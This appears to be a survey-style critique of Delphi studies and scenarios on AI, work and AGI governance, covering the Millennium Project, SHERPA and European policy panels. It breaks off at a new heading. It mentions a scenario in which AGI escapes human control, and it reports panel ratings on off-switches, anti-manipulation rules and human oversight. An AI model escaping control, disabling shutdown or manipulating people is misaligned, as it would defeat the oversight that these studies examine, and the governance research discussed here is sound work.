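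In "It's Complicated – A Mixed Bag", new industries, especially synthetic biology, create at least as many jobs as machines replace. Labour unions and some entrepreneurs push for technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. By the mid-2030s, AGI learns faster than people can retrain, and unemployment rises again. Most countries find a basic income too expensive in the 2020s, with Finland and Switzerland the main exceptions. It becomes affordable in the mid-2030s, when technology lowers the cost of living and governments collect new taxes on carbon, robots and financial transfers.

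In "Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair", governments are too divided to prepare. World unemployment passes 15–20% in the early 2020s and keeps growing, with no guaranteed income system in place. Developers build AGI with few safeguards, and some of it escapes human control. Organised crime accounts for more than 15% of the world economy, and in 2035 a lone attacker kills over 125 million people with a synthetic organism.

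"If Humans Were Free – The Self-Actualization Economy" is the hopeful scenario. Governments study how to pay for a basic income before they need it. Opponents of AGI fail to stop it but force developers to cooperate on safety. As prices fall, the average income a person needs drops below $10,000 a year. Glenn itemises the new money for the payments, including 20% from reducing tax havens and 11% from licensing and taxing robots. Most workers are self-employed, and truck drivers buy the driverless trucks that replace them.

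| Scenario | Employed | Self-employed | Informal economy | Unemployed or in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Complicated | 2 billion | 2 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Political/Economic Turmoil | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| If Humans Were Free | 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |

The scenarios are less distinct than they look. The narrator of "It's Complicated" calls the old fears of mass unemployment unfounded, yet one worker in six in that scenario is unemployed or in transition.

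Glenn also compares the number of people employed or self-employed in 2050 with the about three billion employed in the early 21st century, and concludes that in "Political/Economic Turmoil" technology destroyed more work than it created. But official employment counts normally include informal workers, and he leaves them out of his 2050 totals. If they are included, four billion people are working in that scenario, about a billion more than at the start of the century.

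### From answers to narrative

The last question in the first Delphi asked which themes the scenarios should cover and which present decisions they should illustrate. Participants also left more than 1,000 comments and discussion threads. Glenn had to decide which of these belonged together, which to leave out and what would happen in between. No formula connects the panel's estimates with his figures. The panel's mean unemployment estimate of 24% would amount to about 1.4 billion people in a workforce of six billion, and none of the scenarios has that number.

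A short story by Daheim and Wintermann shows the process on a small scale. They took its theme from experts' comments that empathy and creativity might remain human strengths, and invented the robots and the plot themselves. In the story, set in 2025, machines call in "empathy interventionists" when they can't understand why elderly people are muttering angrily at their home robots.

The death toll from bioterrorism in the scenario "It's Complicated" rose between versions, while the employment figures stayed the same. In the Millennium Project's *Three Alternative Scenarios of Work/Technology 2050* (2016), a draft for the workshops, bioterrorists had killed over two million people in twenty years. In the 2019 version, the toll was at least 25 million. Neither passage gives a source for its figure.

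AGI appears by 2050 in every scenario, although some panellists thought that self-learning AI would arrive only around then or later. Daheim and Wintermann confirm in *Arbeit 2050* that all three stories assume rapid technological change, faster than many people expect. The scenarios therefore explore how politics might respond to AGI, and leave out most of the uncertainty about when it will come.

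Glenn also left out the probabilities, so readers cannot tell which scenario the panel would have thought most likely. The first Delphi had asked participants to rate the likelihood of several developments from 0 to 10, including social unrest followed by political action, and success in some parts of the world but not in others.

### What would count against a scenario

A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true as a whole. If it contained only twenty independent events, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance of all twenty happening would be about 12% (0.9^20). Glenn's scenarios contain many more events, some of them far less likely, so one failed detail is weak evidence against the rest.

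Glenn's accuracy as a forecaster is also hard to judge. If 2050 is peaceful and prosperous, a forecaster who gave "Political/Economic Turmoil" a 60% chance will look worse than one who gave it 10%, but the outcome would not affect Glenn's record because he gave no probability. A 2050 that resembles none of the scenarios would not affect it either, because Daheim and Wintermann accept that other scenarios are conceivable.

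Futurists reply that this objection misunderstands the scenarios' purpose. Daheim and Wintermann write that the three scenarios should help people discuss what is possible and what to do now, and that scenarios are not forecasts. In the Millennium Project's *Global scenarios and national workshops to address future work technology dynamics* (2015), Glenn said he would give the scenarios to countries so they could develop their own long-term strategies. The final publication likewise puts the question of what to do ahead of the question of how many people will be unemployed by when.

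This reply works well for actions that would help in every scenario. The Millennium Project found that no country had calculated when and how it could afford a basic income. The calculation would cost little and be useful in all three scenarios, so a finance ministry could do it without knowing which scenario is most likely.

Expensive choices require at least rough probabilities, which the scenarios do not provide. In "It's Complicated", for example, retraining works well until AGI overtakes it in the mid-2030s, and a government deciding how much to spend on retraining needs to know roughly how likely that is. The claim that scenarios improve preparation could be tested, for instance by comparing the plans of groups that used them with the plans of similar groups that did not, but the study included no such comparison.

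The scenarios do contain some predictions. The project describes "It's Complicated" as a business-as-usual projection and long-term structural unemployment as a "surprise-free forecast". Anything that happens in all three scenarios is also a prediction in practice, because they offer no alternative to it. If AGI has not arrived by 2040, all three will be wrong on that point, and this seems a fairer test than checking them for individual errors.

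### Unemployment in 2025 and 2026

The near-term figures were much too high. UN DESA's *Economic recovery is losing steam, new ILO report says* gives a world unemployment rate of 5% for 2024, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* gives a rate of 4.9% for 2025. Lennon (2026), in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, reports an ILO projection of about 4.9% for 2026.

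A straight line between the first panel's means for 2020 and 2030 gives an unemployment rate of 13.5% for 2025, almost three times the actual rate. To reach the panel's 16% by 2030, unemployment would have to more than triple in about four years. Unemployment also did not reach the 15–20% given for the early 2020s in the "Political/Economic Turmoil" scenario.

The conditions in the question do not explain the gap. Economic and welfare systems have changed far too little since 2015 to have prevented a doubling of unemployment, and technology has kept advancing. There is also no sign that large numbers of displaced workers have moved into informal employment, which the UN Statistics Division describes as widespread and largely unchanged since 2015. This weakens the better defence, that the official rate misses people in insecure work. Young people may be the first to suffer. One in five young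 people worldwide is not in employment, education or training, and the ILO warns that AI could make their position worse.

The respondents who rated themselves more expert in AI were less accurate in the short run, since they had expected 14% by 2020. This weakens Daheim and Wintermann's suggestion that the higher estimates reflected greater knowledge, though it doesn't show that those respondents are wrong about 2050.

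One of the study's general conclusions has proved more accurate than the panel's numbers. Glenn wrote that technology improves faster than people think but takes longer to apply than seems reasonable, though he added that the internet might shorten the delay. Unemployment has stayed stable during years of rapid progress in AI, as one would expect if the delay is still long.

A miss can also be partial. In "It's Complicated", a "Great World Recession II" begins in 2021 because governments failed to learn from the financial crisis of 2008. A severe world recession came in 2020, but a pandemic caused it. Without a scoring rule fixed in advance, readers can count this as a hit or a miss depending on their opinion of the scenarios.

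### The workshops, the 93 actions and their users

The Nodes took the scenarios to about 30 workshops. The project's own counts of the countries involved range from 18 to 29. Participants split into groups on government, business and labour, education, science and technology, and culture, and produced over 250 suggestions. The project condensed these to 93 actions, and in the second half of 2018 five more Real-Time Delphi panels rated how effective and how feasible each would be. Daheim and Wintermann count 781 participations, without correcting for people who joined more than one panel.

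The government panel gave its highest score for effectiveness, 7.12 out of 10, to a national agency for forecasting and assessing technology. A tax on robots and other new technologies scored lowest of the 22 actions, at 5.84, although robots help fund the basic income in the scenario "If Humans Were Free". International standards for narrow and general AI, with a system to enforce them, scored 6.72 for effectiveness and 5.62 for feasibility. The project later ran a separate Delphi study on the governance of AGI.

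The exact ranking is not very reliable. If individual ratings typically varied by two points, the average of 150 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.16. The gap between the best and worst government actions is much larger than that, but the fifth (6.91) and sixth (6.86) differ by only 0.05, and the summary lists only the top five. The 93 actions also don't form a single ranking, because three panels used a scale of 1 to 5 and two used a scale of 1 to 10.

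There is little evidence that governments used any of this. The Millennium Project reports that it shared the results with government departments in over 50 countries, but this does not show that anyone acted on them. Node chairs organised the workshops, so a workshop in a country is not evidence that its government requested one. The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology Scenarios, Workshops, and Strategies* (2017) lists countries that had held workshops and presents more than 90 strategies, but names no government that had adopted any of the strategies.

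Experts from the European Commission took part in the Delphis or workshops. Eva Kaili, a member of the European Parliament who chaired its panel on science and technology, called the final report "valuable input for policymaking", though her praise does not show that the report led to any policy. Wintermann, who had co-written the companion studies, also endorsed the report.

The clearest recorded use of the scenarios by outsiders was artistic. A comment on a Millennium Project page describes the Inspire project, which worked with future scenarios, particularly these three, and included an exhibition at the Greek museum organisation MOMus.

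## The Millennium Project's Real-Time Delphi on governing AGI

In December 2022 the Millennium Project launched another three-phase study, this time on how governments and international bodies should manage the arrival of AGI. Jerome Glenn, who wrote the scenarios of work in 2050, led this study too. His team first collected the views of 55 AI leaders on 22 questions. A larger and more mixed panel then rated possible rules and institutions in a Real-Time Delphi. Finally, five writers produced scenarios running to 2035. The Delphi panelists judged what people should do about AGI rather than when it will arrive, so their results are closer to proposed norms than to forecasts.

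### Twenty-two questions and 55 leaders

The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) lists the questions and the 55 people involved. The questions cover how AGI might emerge, which values it should have, how to regulate it and how to keep it under control. They range from the practical, such as which enforcement powers a treaty would need, to the more speculative, such as whether future AGIs should have rights. Six of the people are anonymous, and the others include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

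Fewer than half of the 55 answered the questions directly. In slides for a planning meeting in Dubai, The Millennium Project (2023) said the team had interviewed "about 25" people and documented another 30. The entry for Altman gives YouTube and OpenAI's blog as its sources, so documenting apparently meant finding relevant passages in people's existing public statements. Such passages can show what worries Altman, but he was responding to whatever his interviewer or audience wanted to know. If he never mentioned treaties, nobody can tell whether he opposed them or had not thought about them.

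The Project was careful about this distinction at first. Its August 2023 press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*, described the results as a distillation of "interviews and collected insights". When it announced the completed study three years later, The Millennium Project (2026) referred to "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers".

Glenn wanted Phase 1 to produce a list of issues for the Delphi, which did not require 55 interviews. A good objection belongs on such a list whoever raises it. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, provided the funding. Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, both from the institute, were among the 55 interviewees.

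### How the Delphi worked

The Real-Time Delphi ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. According to The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people signed in and 229 of them gave at least one answer. Glenn's team recruited participants through the Project's national Nodes and its other contacts, and also sought people who were not AI specialists. The participants included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a former Chilean energy minister, two science-fiction writers and five people from one Spanish firm. Glenn and Theodore Gordon also took part, Gordon almost sixty years after his RAND study.

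The team defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously, solving novel problems as well as humans or better. The code-editing condition is unusual. A machine that could do most human jobs but not alter its own program would have met Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, but would not be AGI under this one. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a later set of slides, separates matching human performance from editing code. "Early AGI" matches humans across diverse cognitive tasks, and some people say it already exists, while "mid AGI" can rewrite its own code and might arrive in two to five years. In these terms, the 2023 panel was in effect rating rules for mid AGI.

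The first six questions listed 41 possible requirements for governing non-military AGI. Participants gave each one a score of up to 10 and could add comments. Many of the requirements assume that national governments license AGI systems and a UN agency certifies the governments' licensing procedures. The next five questions each described a model of global governance, and participants rated how effective it would be on a five-point scale from very high to very low. In the last question, participants could describe a model of their own.

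The Millennium Project did not report how many participants returned to the form before the deadline or whether any scores changed, so it is unclear how far the exercise worked as a Delphi rather than an ordinary survey.

### Which requirements the panel favoured

The panel gave its highest ratings to simple rules that keep humans in control of an AGI and able to recognise it, and lower ratings to the mechanisms for enforcing such rules. The table shows the five requirements with the highest share of 9s and 10s and the five with the lowest.

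| Requirement | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change an AGI | 73% |
| Humans and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that violates its operating rules | 70% |
| No subliminal or psychological manipulation of humans | 68% |
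| Users keep a log of the AGI's use, like a flight recorder | 33% |
| All AGIs contain UN governance software that updates continually | 33% |
| Software in the AGI lets governments audit it continuously | 29% |
| An AGI has a rich capacity for self-reflection and compassion | 29% |
| A UN agency learns from the verification of treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | 28% |

In these shares, a rating of 8 counts the same as a rating of 2. The 28% for learning from weapons treaties doesn't mean that the other 72% opposed it, but readers can't distinguish mild support from opposition because the Project published no average ratings for the requirements. It also didn't publish how many people rated each one.

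The sixth question ended with an option called "Others", which 31% of respondents rated 9 or 10, a higher share than three of the specific requirements received. Some participants presumably had an idea of their own in mind, but the result suggests that a share of about 30% is weak evidence for anything.

Ratings also differed between two similar requirements. While 74% of respondents gave a 9 or 10 to the rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI, only 60% did so for the rule that it must specify that its output comes from an AGI. The rules differ slightly, since the first also forbids posing as a person, but the 14-point gap between them is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the five governance models.

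The comments show that participants used the scale in different ways. One gave UN governance software a 7 because they liked the idea but thought it unrealistic. In another comment, a participant justified a 10 for monitoring early signs of superintelligence by writing that "scoring this highly makes it more likely those discussions will happen". A low score could therefore mean that a participant thought a rule was bad or only that it was hard to implement, and a high score could be an attempt to influence the report.

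### Five models of global governance

The Project ranked the models by the share of respondents who rated them high or very high for effectiveness. The table adds the number of people behind each share.

| Model | How it would work | Published share | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body with narrow AI | Governments, companies, academics and NGOs govern together, helped by narrow AI systems that each carry out one task and report back continually | 51% | 90 | 54 | 35 |
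| Several agencies | A new UN AGI agency leads, and existing bodies for telecommunications, trade and development take on some functions | 47% | 85 | 54 | 45 |
| Decentralised AGI | AGI emerges from the interactions of many developers, and nobody owns it | 45% | 84 | 57 | 46 |
| Supervised computing centres | A treaty puts the most powerful AI chips in a few centres under international supervision, with equal access for all member countries | 42% | 75 | 41 | 64 |
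| Two divisions | A UN AI agency has one division for narrow AI, including frontier models, and another for AGI | 41% | 78 | 63 | 49 |

None of the models had clear majority support. The leading model's published 51% is the sum of two rounded percentages. Its unrounded share is 50.3%, or 90 people out of 179, so it would have had no majority if one of those 90 had not supported it.

The order of the models is also uncertain. Supervised computing centres came fourth, just ahead of the two-division model, but also attracted the most opposition. If the five answers are scored from 5 points down to 1, the two-division model moves ahead, with an average of 3.16 against 3.07. A random sample of experts would have given each share a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The respondents were not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

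Participants rated each model separately and did not have to choose between them. This makes sense if the models can be combined, as some could. For example, a UN agency that leads several others might also have two divisions. But the ratings don't show which model the panel would have picked, or whether supporters of one model would have accepted another.

Glenn had formed a view of the options before the panel saw them. The Project's phase 1 page lists seven possible models, with short verdicts, from a paper he wrote for the European Commission. He thought a "TransInstitution", his name for the multi-stakeholder body, might be the most effective, though also the hardest to establish. He considered a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, "likely to be too static". The panel then gave its highest rating to a version of the TransInstitution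 and was not asked about an IAEA-like agency under that name. There is no evidence that Glenn steered the scores, but they differed so little that the choice and wording of the options may have mattered more than the panel's opinions.

### From ratings to recommendations

The executive summary of the 2024 report contains 38 recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users, some of them repeated. The Millennium Project introduces them only as potential regulations to consider, but the summary leaves out the participants' scores. Advice to give AGI a compassionate capability, which 29% of raters scored 9 or 10, appears directly below advice to make it identify its output as AI, which 74% scored 9 or 10. Of the 41 requirements, 19 received a 9 or 10 from fewer than half of those who rated them.

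The summary also treats some popular items oddly. The recommendations don't directly include a switch that lets humans turn an AGI off, although 70% had given this a 9 or 10. The closest is a rule that an AGI cannot operate its own power switch "without some predetermined procedure", a qualification that wasn't in the item the panel rated.

In September 2024 the Project and two other organisations sent the incoming president of the UN General Assembly an open letter with 230 signatures, asking for work to begin on a UN convention on AI. Angelica (2024), in *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, overstated the study's result, writing that it had found a hybrid of human and AI governance most likely to align AI development with human rights and well-being. Respondents had been asked only how effective the model would be, and barely half had rated it high or very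 high. Angelica disclosed that she was an adviser to the Project.

### Objections from inside the panel

Glenn's team published many of the participants' comments, which are probably more useful than the scores. Several participants doubted that anyone could enforce the rules. "If private ownership of computing equipment is possible none of this can be enforced," one wrote. Another thought that compulsory registration would drive developers underground, and proposed offering early access to the best chips to those who volunteer for monitoring. A third pointed out that treaties on land mines, drugs and nuclear weapons had had limited success even though inspectors could see and count the objects.

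Participants raised technical objections to some of the most popular requirements. One warned that an off-switch could have destructive effects if an AGI was running something important, and that attackers might use it. This participant suggested switching off parts of the system instead. Others asked what would count as proof that an AGI shares human values, given that nobody can prove this about another person. Another wrote that "provable AGI seems like a fantasy", because outsiders can judge a mind only by what it does.

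The panel also strongly supported "Asimov's three laws of robotics", rules from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, and 60% rated respect for them at 9 or 10. One participant objected that Asimov invented the laws as a plot device and repeatedly showed how they fail. This serious criticism went unanswered, and the laws appear among the recommendations for developers.

Participants disagreed sharply about the UN. One called it "the only feasible location" for participatory global governance of AI, while another called it "not a trustworthy organization". A third preferred private competition to public regulation and asked who would regulate the regulators. Several said that a civilian agency would have little control over military projects, where AGI might appear first. The six questions on requirements excluded military systems, so the scores do not cover this problem.

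With rounds, the organisers could have asked the panel to respond to such arguments, as Gordon and Helmer did with the argument about embryos in 1964. For example, everyone might have rated the off-switch again after reading the warning about critical systems.

### The case for a broad panel

The Project went beyond AI specialists on principle. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* argues that governance will fail if only "a small circle of experts and powerful states" designs it. It also argues that trusted rules would need the cooperation of politicians, diplomats, lawyers and ethicists, so these people should help to write them. The 2024 report adds that the exercise had educational value for those who signed in just to read.

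This argument is partly right. A lawyer may see that a logging requirement threatens privacy when an engineer does not, and a rule from a panel in many countries has a better claim to legitimacy than one from a few companies in California. But breadth helps less in judging which governance model would be effective, because that requires predictions about both institutions and computer chips, and most participants had no special knowledge of at least one of the two. Glenn's team did not publish separate results for AI researchers, diplomats and futurists, which would have shown whether these groups disagreed.

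The panel's members also came largely from one network of futurists and their contacts, so the panel was less broad than it looked. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men. About 3% of the panel came from Africa, 17% from Asia and 39% from Europe. These regional percentages appear to include people who did not answer, because they fit a total of 306 people but not 229. For example, the figure given for Europe is 38.56%, which is 118 out of 306.

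Later descriptions do not clearly distinguish the people who signed in from those who answered. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) refers to a survey of "335 people from 65 countries", which is close to the number who signed in but almost 50% more than the 229 who answered. No governance model received more than 190 ratings. The publisher's description of Glenn's book mentions 300 AGI experts and 47 countries. The number of countries matches the participants named in the 2024 report. The figure of 300 would be roughly right if it combined the 229 respondents with the 55 leaders from phase 1, but the team had chosen many of the respondents because they were not AGI experts.

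### Scenarios to 2035

On 15 August 2026 the Project released all three phases in one 169-page publication. Phase 3 presents five scenarios for how AGI governance might develop by 2035, ranging from failure to success. Glenn, Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood and Jose Cordeiro wrote the scenarios. The Project noted when it launched this phase that Todorova, Wood and Cordeiro chair or co-chair its Nodes in Bulgaria, the United Kingdom and Venezuela. Goertzel heads SingularityNET, which the Delphi had used as its example of decentralised AGI.

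In 2023 Glenn's team planned to use the scenarios to "test several governance models". Writing a scenario can reveal a gap in a model, for example by forcing the writer to explain who would inspect a secret military laboratory. It can't show that the model would work, because the writer also decides what the laboratory does.

### The book and the Council of Presidents

The clearest use of the Delphi results is in Glenn's own work. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025), published by the academic press De Gruyter, reproduces phases 1 and 2 and adds his hopeful scenario of work in 2050, with a new subtitle that credits AGI. It has a foreword by Goertzel. The book made the results easier to find and cite, but it is not evidence that anyone else relied on them.

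A better candidate for outside influence is a panel on AGI convened by the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. In *Governance of the transition to AGI*, a post on his blog dw2 (2025), David Wood explains that the Council consists of former Assembly presidents, who meet every year to discuss how to support the UN and its current president. He compares it to the British House of Lords. The Council called for the panel of experts at a meeting in Seoul in 2024. Glenn chaired it, with eight other members, including Bengio, Russell, Tallinn, Todorova and the Chinese AI governance scholar Lan Xue. The panel presented a draft to the Council in Bratislava in April 2025 and published its report on 28 May.

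The panel warned that AGI might arrive within the decade and that humans might not be able to regain control of it. It asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and discuss four proposals:

- a global observatory to track progress and warn governments
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a feasibility study for a UN agency

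The Project says its study led the Council to ask Glenn to form and chair the panel. This is plausible, but the Council's call for a panel, as Wood quotes it, does not mention the study. The similarity in wording is easier to confirm. The panel's terms of reference, reproduced in UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), the Spanish edition of its report, define AGI in almost the same words as the Delphi report, including the condition that it can edit its code. The terms attribute this definition to most AGI experts, but it was the Delphi organisers' own, and they had not asked the Delphi participants to rate it.

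There is less evidence that the ratings influenced the recommendations. The report mentions the Delphi only in Glenn's biography and does not cite it in the footnotes. The footnotes do cite a separate proposal for a framework convention from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank where panel member José Villalobos is a research associate. That proposal is at least as likely a source for the panel's convention as the Delphi, in which 57% of respondents gave a 9 or 10 to compliance with a possible UN convention. The Delphi questionnaire had also assumed a UN agency that certifies licences, whereas the panel asked only whether one was feasible.

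The report also does not independently confirm the Delphi's findings, because five of the nine panel members, including Glenn, were involved in the Millennium Project's work. Bengio, Russell and Tallinn had been among the 55 leaders of phase 1, Russell had also taken part in the Delphi, and Todorova was writing one of the scenarios. Some press coverage overstated the report's official standing. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* attributed the warning to the United Nations.

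### Later steps at the UN

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The UN's official account of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, describes a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to help governments build consensus. The decision came three months after Glenn's panel published its report, and readers could easily take it for a response.

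The plan for both bodies predates Glenn's panel, which makes the order of events misleading. A UN advisory group proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), published that September. The same month, governments agreed the Global Digital Compact, which called for both. Glenn's panel did not start meeting until January 2025, and its report describes the UN scientific panel as a product of the Compact.

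The Project did have a documented chance to influence the Compact. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the UN from early 2023, Glenn argued that governments were paying too little attention to AGI as distinct from narrow AI. The paper predates the Delphi, so the panel's ratings could not have contributed to any effect it had. Glenn mainly asked for AGI to be treated separately, but the bodies that governments created deal with AI in general.

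Glenn continued to press for it. In September 2025 he dined with members of the Council and Annalena Baerbock, the new president of the General Assembly. His *Mini Trip Report* (2025) records that they discussed giving the scientific panel a working group on AGI. The panel still had none by May 2026, although Bengio had become its co-chair. Glenn's slides quote Bengio explaining that most members worried more about present harms, inequality and concentration of power. Bengio wrote that the pushback against more hypothetical risks came "from industry-affiliated members but also from ordinary academics".

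The special session had not happened either. In March, an open letter issued through the Club of Rome, which Fucsko (2026) evaluated in *A Necessary Precaution*, still called for one, and in May Glenn listed a request from member states among his points for discussion. The scientific panel published a preliminary report in July, and its co-chairs presented the findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the panel's next annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

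## Delphi studies on AI ethics principles and policy priorities

The Millennium Project asked its panel how to govern a technology that did not yet exist, whereas academic Delphi studies on policy have mostly dealt with AI already in use. Their organisers ask which harms matter most, which remedies should come first and which principles developers should follow.

Delphi studies on AI ethics principles and policy priorities are fairly rare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI, which covered health care, manufacturing and general capabilities. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, found plenty of earlier work on single sectors and abstract principles but very little on specific laws and institutions.

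### How regulation dropped out of the SHERPA study

SHERPA was an EU-funded project on the ethics of "smart information systems", its term for AI combined with big data analytics. Its Delphi study ran for three rounds, from October 2019 to October 2020. Santiago, Stahl and colleagues (2020) report in *Delphi Study Report* that the team invited 231 experts, half of them women, and hoped for about 60 participants. The rounds produced 41, 26 and 43 usable responses. Nobody claimed the €10 vouchers that the team offered as compensation in the second round.

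In the first round, respondents answered open questions. They mentioned lack of transparency 19 times, and bias and lack of privacy 17 times each. Regulation was the most common remedy, both among measures they knew of (18 mentions) and among those they proposed (13). In the second round, they rated 39 issues and 52 possible measures from 1 to 5. They rated each measure separately for desirability, feasibility and probability, and the team averaged the three ratings. The 15 measures with the highest averages went on to the last round, and none was regulatory.

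| Type of measure | Number | Desirability | Feasibility | Probability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 18 | 3.70 | 3.31 | 2.79 | 3.26 |
| Technical | 8 | 4.34 | 3.56 | 3.29 | 3.73 |
| Other, such as codes of conduct and education campaigns | 26 | 4.12 | 3.85 | 3.49 | 3.82 |

The apparent verdict against regulation surprised Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, but much of it comes from averaging the ratings. Regulatory measures trailed the "other" group by 0.42 points on desirability and 0.70 on probability. The probability rating is a forecast about politics, yet it counted as much as desirability. Four regulatory measures, including better enforcement of human rights law, scored at least 4 for desirability and still dropped out. High-level expert groups, which already existed, were among the five least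 desirable of the 26 "other" measures, but they went through because respondents found them feasible and probable.

The pessimism about regulation was probably also excessive. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024, though the Act was not one of the 18 measures the panel rated.

In the last round, respondents could each pick three of the 15 measures for immediate action. Of the 43 respondents, 16 chose methods for systematically testing AI systems, more than chose any other measure. Frameworks and toolkits for project management got 13 votes and stakeholder dialogue got 10. Investigative journalism, which had the highest average in the second round, got only five. Respondents also suggested ways to tell whether a measure had worked, with indicators ranging from the number of published articles to "world peace".

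Stahl and colleagues concluded that the experts had not reached a consensus, perhaps because "AI" is too broad a concept. The study's design is a simpler explanation. Nobody rated the same item twice, so the study could not have shown opinions converging, and the team named no consensus threshold. The ethics approval required responses to stay anonymous even to the organisers, so they couldn't follow anyone from one round to the next, and the true drop-out rate is unknown. Unless some people answered twice, at least 17 of the 43 respondents in the last round had given no usable answer in the second round.

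Santiago and colleagues described the panel's result as "consensus toward the least common denominator", since most of the winning measures were cheap and easy to adopt. Contrary to the panel's view on regulation, SHERPA later recommended stronger EU rules, an EU agency for AI and ethics officers inside organisations. The findings on ethical issues had more influence. Stahl (2021) used them and SHERPA's case studies as the basis for a book chapter on the ethics of AI.

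### Priorities for research on forecasting AI

Ross Gruetzemacher, who had surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018, later led a Delphi study on research priorities for AI forecasting. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that 15 of the 32 invited experts took part. Five worked at universities, four in industry, four at non-profits and two in government. They first answered open questions about which problems and methods to prioritise. Four facilitators merged the answers into lists and put them in a shared document for anonymous discussion, which drew two minor comments. Three participants dropped out, and the other 12 rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

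The research question rated most important was how best to validate forecasts of AI progress (mean score 4.62), followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision makers (4.54) and which questions matter for near-term decisions (4.48). Two questions tied for the lowest mean score, 3.00. One was whether researchers could identify a "minimum viable timeline", such as a date with a 10% chance of strong AI. The other was how to develop a discipline that measures AI as psychometrics measures human abilities.

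Among the methods, combinations of statistics and expert judgment scored 4.52, and the Delphi method scored 3.69. Forecasting tournaments scored only 2.99, even though a third of the panel had helped develop forecasting platforms such as prediction markets.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues set no consensus threshold and ranked the items by mean score. That suits a study of priorities, but the exact order means little. Participants could skip items, so the top question had only eight ratings, and some methods had only two. The standard error of the top question's mean is about 0.26, nearly twice the gap between first and third place. Because of a copying error, the facilitators also left out "What are the most important forecasting targets?", the lead question of the group they had placed first.

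The documented use of the ratings is the same paper's research agenda, which also includes the organisers' own ideas. The organisers suggested a new discipline for measuring AI as one way to evaluate progress, although the panel had ranked this question joint last. They also told newcomers to begin with literature reviews, which they said the experts had scored as the most feasible method. But in their table, expert adjustment, in which experts correct a statistical forecast, scores higher for feasibility (4.60) than literature reviews (4.43). They warned against dismissing low-scoring questions, since at least one expert had named each as a priority. This is a fair point, but it makes the ratings less useful for deciding what to leave out.

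### A policy Delphi on European AI rules

In both studies, the organisers were looking for shared priorities. A policy Delphi is instead meant to bring out opposing positions, so its organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree and often ask them separately how desirable and how probable a policy is.

Ojanen and colleagues ran what they believe is the first policy Delphi on AI governance itself, between April and June 2024. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. In all, 29 people took part, three of them from industry. The organisers admitted newcomers to the second round to widen the range of views. They shared only general findings from the first round, and the second questionnaire covered different topics.

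The clearest result was a gap between what respondents wanted and what they expected. Most respondents (86%) considered strong international institutions for AI by 2030 desirable or very desirable, but only 28% thought them likely or very likely. New forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels, scored 4.14 for desirability and 2.82 for probability. If Ojanen and colleagues had averaged the two ratings, as the SHERPA team did, both policies would have received middling scores that hid this gap.

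The written comments showed disagreements that were not visible in the ratings. Respondents gave similar scores for the overall risk from AI, but some were worried about harm to society in the next few years and others about human survival in the long run. They also proposed very different remedies for Europe's dependence on American companies. One wanted a "CERN for AI", named after the joint European physics laboratory, with €100 billion in funding over ten years. Another thought that Europe should leave the "AI race mentality" behind and first ask what its societies need. The study had no step in which participants replied to one another's comments, so neither had to answer the other's argument.

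The panel widely agreed that the AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act, and national authorities should have enough resources. It also broadly opposed continued reliance on self-regulation by industry, although only one person from industry answered the second questionnaire. Two other proposals, on regulating chips and computing power and on the value of international agreements, fell just short of the lowest consensus level. Cooperation through the UN had the lowest mean of five international forums, at 2.79, while the Millennium Project's panel had preferred a multi-stakeholder body to its other governance models.

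There is no record that EU institutions used the results. In 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital laws. Ojanen and colleagues fear it could remove some of the enforcement tools their panel considered essential.

### One item under two thresholds

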